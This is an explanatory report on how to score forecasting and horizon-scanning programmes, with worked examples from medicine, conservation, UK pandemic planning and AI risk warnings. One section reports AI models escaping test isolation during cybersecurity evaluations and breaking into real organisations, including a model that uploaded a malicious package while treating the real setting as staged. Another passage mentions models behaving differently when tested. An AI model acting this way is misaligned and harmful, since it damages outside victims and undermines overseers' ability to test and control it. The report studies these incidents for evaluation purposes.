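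A review of the classified assessment's method may help more. Officials are considering using several scenarios for a risk instead of one, and plan to apply the review's lessons from 2027. An escaped agent could then have one scenario in which engineers remove it in an afternoon and another in which they need five days, each with its own trigger and budget.

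## Scoring what scanning programmes caught and missed

A government that ties funding to warnings needs to know how often they come true, but few scanning programmes check. Scoring is mostly careful record-keeping, but small choices about what counts as a hit can make a failure look like a success.

### How to run a fair test

The evaluator first saves the warning exactly as first published, because publicity often differs from the document. For example, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. But a co-author said it covered "the next five to ten years", according to the University of Cambridge. An AI attack in 2025 falls outside the five-year window but inside the ten-year one.

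Next, the evaluator defines what counts as a hit before looking at what happened. "By the end of 2027, at least 100 UK customers lose money because hidden text misled a shopping agent" is specific enough, but "more fraud involving shopping agents" is too loose. Someone outside the programme should then list the relevant events without seeing the scan, because staff tend to remember the events they predicted.

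Suppose a programme lists 20 issues, and eight relevant events occur, five of which were on the list. Its precision is 5/20, or 25 per cent, and its recall is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. The other 15 issues are false alarms if their deadlines have passed. The evaluator also scores a simple baseline, such as last year's list, to judge whether the programme's scores are good.

| List | Issues | Issues that occurred | Events missed | Precision | Recall |
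|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's | 20 | 5 | 3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Last year's, unchanged | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 50% |
| Everything anyone suggested | 100 | 8 | 0 | 8% | 100% |

A programme can always raise its recall by listing more, so lists should be the same length when an evaluator compares them.

This year's list scores one event higher than last year's, which could easily be luck. If the two lists share 14 issues, the whole difference comes from the six that the programme added and the six it dropped. Even if the true precision were 25 per cent for new lists and 20 per cent for old ones, an evaluator would need about 1,100 issues of each kind, or 55 years of annual lists, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Programmes could get an answer sooner by agreeing on definitions and pooling their results.

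Lead time can change the score too. Suppose the five warnings came 2, 4, 9, 14 and 30 months before the events. If the agency needs six months to respond, only three came early enough, and the share of events it could have acted on falls to 3/8, or 37.5 per cent.

### Vague wording, hindsight and prevention

Brundage and colleagues described "highly realistic" fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory comments. In March 2022 a fake video appeared to show Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude and fooled few people, so a strict scorer would reject it as a match for that description and a generous one would accept it. Two people should score each item separately, and the evaluator should publish both totals.

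Some wording is almost impossible to score. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged that by 2025 generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". One wholly new risk would not prove this wrong, and "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year. The government updated the web page in April 2025, so an evaluator should find the original text before scoring it.

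Hindsight distorts memory as well as judgement. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later recalled their answers, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Evaluators can reduce this effect by relying on written records and mixing in warnings from other years, with the dates removed.

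Prevention makes scoring harder, because a good warning may stop the event it describes. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. By October, nobody could tell whether the caution had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. OpenAI released the full model in November and no wave of misuse followed, which suggests the fear was exaggerated for that model.

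Evaluators should look for comparison cases, such as a country that ignored the warning. If they find none, they can report a range. If precautions might have prevented the predicted harm in four of the 15 false alarms in the example, the programme's precision is between 25 per cent (5/20) and 45 per cent (9/20).

### What published evaluations found

The most developed evaluations come from medicine. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) knew of no earlier quantitative study of how accurate early warning systems for health technology were. They examined the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which alerted the health service to new drugs and devices. They treated its predictions like diagnostic test results, comparing each one with experts' views of the technology's impact three to five years later. The centre had correctly picked out 71 per cent of the technologies the experts considered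 important.

That figure covers only technologies the centre had noticed. If it had noticed 80 per cent of all the important ones, for example, its overall recall would have been 0.8 × 0.71, or 57 per cent. Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, addressed this gap by checking the centre's work on drugs against databases kept by its users and foreign partners. Members of both teams worked at the University of Birmingham, which hosted the centre, so neither evaluation was fully independent.

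The annual conservation scan has the clearest long-term record. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) checked the 15 topics on the scan's first list, from 2009, against scientific papers and news reports. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. The list's precision is 33 per cent if only widespread effects count, and 73 per cent if moderate ones count too. Sutherland and colleagues were checking their own scan, and they reviewed only the topics on its list, so their results can't show what it missed.

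*Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) puts the scan's annual budget at only £9,000. The organisers find that their most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Specific issues are also much easier to score.

Some newer studies compare a scan with another agency's list, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, started with the 1,703 medical technologies that Singapore's scan identified from 2020 to 2023. They compared those it had prioritised and assessed in depth with ten trends that a Canadian agency chose in 2022.

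The design of a Spanish study, *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025), would be more useful for AI. The study examined scans from 2016 to 2023 and recorded which source had led to each technology. An AI team that did the same could learn whether its hits came from forums, patents or experts, and spend less time on sources that mostly produced false alarms.

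No AI scanning programme appears to have published a comparable score. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (April 2026) points out that the field has no standard guidance on reporting how scans identify, select and prioritise items.

### When models under test broke into real systems

An evaluator also needs a reliable list of what happened, which can be hard to get. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic initially reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

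In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access and asked to steal a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after recognising that the target was real.

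Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. In its written reasoning, the model treated the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. The first search therefore had a recall of at most 75 per cent. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the AI Security Institute had separately reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in the institute's own testing, where it had deliberately given the model internet access.

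Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it thought the cases were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. When it recreated elements of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30 per cent of the time. An evaluator who had classified the incidents in July as faulty test setups would have needed to reclassify them in September.

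### How earlier AI warnings scored

A document can name a hazard correctly but get the timing wrong, or get both right without prompting anyone to act. The table scores naming and timing for the 2018 report and for three papers the UK government published in October 2023.

| Hazard | 2018 report | UK papers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Named, but autonomous attacks came after the five-year period | Named for 2025, and they happened that year |
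| Chatbot harm to vulnerable users | Outside its scope | No category or heading of its own, though cases existed |
| Models breaking into real systems during tests | Outside its scope | Similar behaviour named, but in released open-source models |

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate misuse, so counting the accidents as misses would be unfair. They knew of no publicly documented AI attack, but they expected attackers to use AI to write tailored phishing messages, imitate voices, choose targets and respond to a victim's defences. The voice fraud against a British energy company happened 13 months after their report.

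Autonomous hacking took much longer. The clearest early case is the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic disclosed it in November 2025, seven years and nine months after the 2018 report and nearly three years after the five-year period ended.

Brundage and colleagues also cited a survey in which 62 per cent of respondents at a security conference expected AI attacks within 12 months. No clear public case seems to have appeared in that time, but AI's role in an attack can be hard to prove, so a forecast can be scored only if it names an event that somebody would notice.

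The 2018 report described 19 types of misuse, some of which had already begun. Xinjiang's police surveillance system existed by then, for example, so the entry on state surveillance earns little credit as a forecast. The evaluator should record how common each type was in 2018 and give credit only for a clear increase. A full score would cover all 19 types, because checking only the hazards that are now well known would miss the false alarms.

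The UK papers did better on cyberattacks. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* quotes their forecast that AI would probably help create faster, more effective and larger attacks by 2025. Anthropic disclosed an AI-assisted extortion campaign 22 months later, in August 2025, which counts as a hit if "by 2025" includes the whole year. The hazard was also easy to name because it was already on the 2018 list.

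The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) missed chatbot harm. It listed eight kinds of future risk, and none specifically described a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to do something dangerous. The government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) had no heading for this harm either, though it acknowledged leaving out many risks. The harm could be counted under "misapplication by a non-malicious actor", but that category would cover almost any accident.

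Officials could have spotted this risk at the time. On 5 October 2023, 20 days before Annex A came out, an English court jailed a man who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. The court heard that a chatbot on the companion app Replika had encouraged him. Italy had already acted against Replika that February.

Annex A came much closer to anticipating the break-ins. In one scenario for the late 2020s, open-source AI agents put their goals ahead of avoiding collateral damage and hijacked data and computing resources. Annex A also raised the possibility that models would recognise when they were being tested and behave differently, which could hide dangerous behaviour. Mythos 5 instead treated real systems as part of a test, so a safeguard against models that behave well only in tests would not have helped.

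It is hard to show that any of these documents prompted action. The 2018 report may have contributed to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, since Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-authored both the report and the GPT-2 paper. But that also means OpenAI already had people who worried about misuse. The UK government published its papers shortly before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but it had already announced the summit in June.

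A real incident had a much clearer effect. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records within two days, although a general warning about such agents had been public for nearly three years. Anthropic accepts that it and its partner could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly, and says its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents.

### The right hazard and the wrong plan

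Preparing for the wrong version of a hazard can do as much harm as missing it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) documents the clearest case. From 2005 until Covid arrived, the UK's risk assessments described pandemic flu as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. Officials put its likelihood at 3 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over ten years. They also listed new infectious diseases other than flu separately, so the system did well if scored only on whether it named the hazard.

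| Scenario in the 2019 assessment | People ill | Deaths | Assumption about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu | 32.8 million | 820,000 | Leaves out the effect of countermeasures |
| Another new disease | 2,000 | 200 | Basic contact tracing controls it |

Covid spread on the scale of the flu scenario, but officials had included contact tracing only in the scenario for a small outbreak. More than 200,000 people in the UK died, over a thousand times the number in the scenario for a new disease other than flu.

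The health department had based that smaller scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Its expert advisers had called an outbreak of that kind likely, but warned that they couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The Inquiry considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a related disease, and disagreed with the witnesses who called Covid a "black swan", meaning an event nobody could have foreseen. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), Baroness Hallett, the chair, concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic".

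Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that her team lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. That constraint was real, but planning for even one more scenario, a new disease that spread as widely as flu, could have revealed that the country had no way to trace contacts on that scale.

The assessments were also wrong about what plans existed. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. An evaluator should therefore ask to see each plan that an assessment cites.

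The Inquiry's findings also complicate the case for giving each risk to one department. A pandemic requires decisions about borders, schools and the economy that a health department can't make alone. The Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead preparations for emergencies that affect the whole of government. A severe AI incident could need the same arrangement if it disrupted hospitals, banks and councils at once.

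An evaluator of AI warnings should also check whether a plan for the hazard as described would have worked against what happened. A plan based on Annex A probably would not have worked against the 2026 break-ins, because it would have focused on open-source models instead of closed models being tested.
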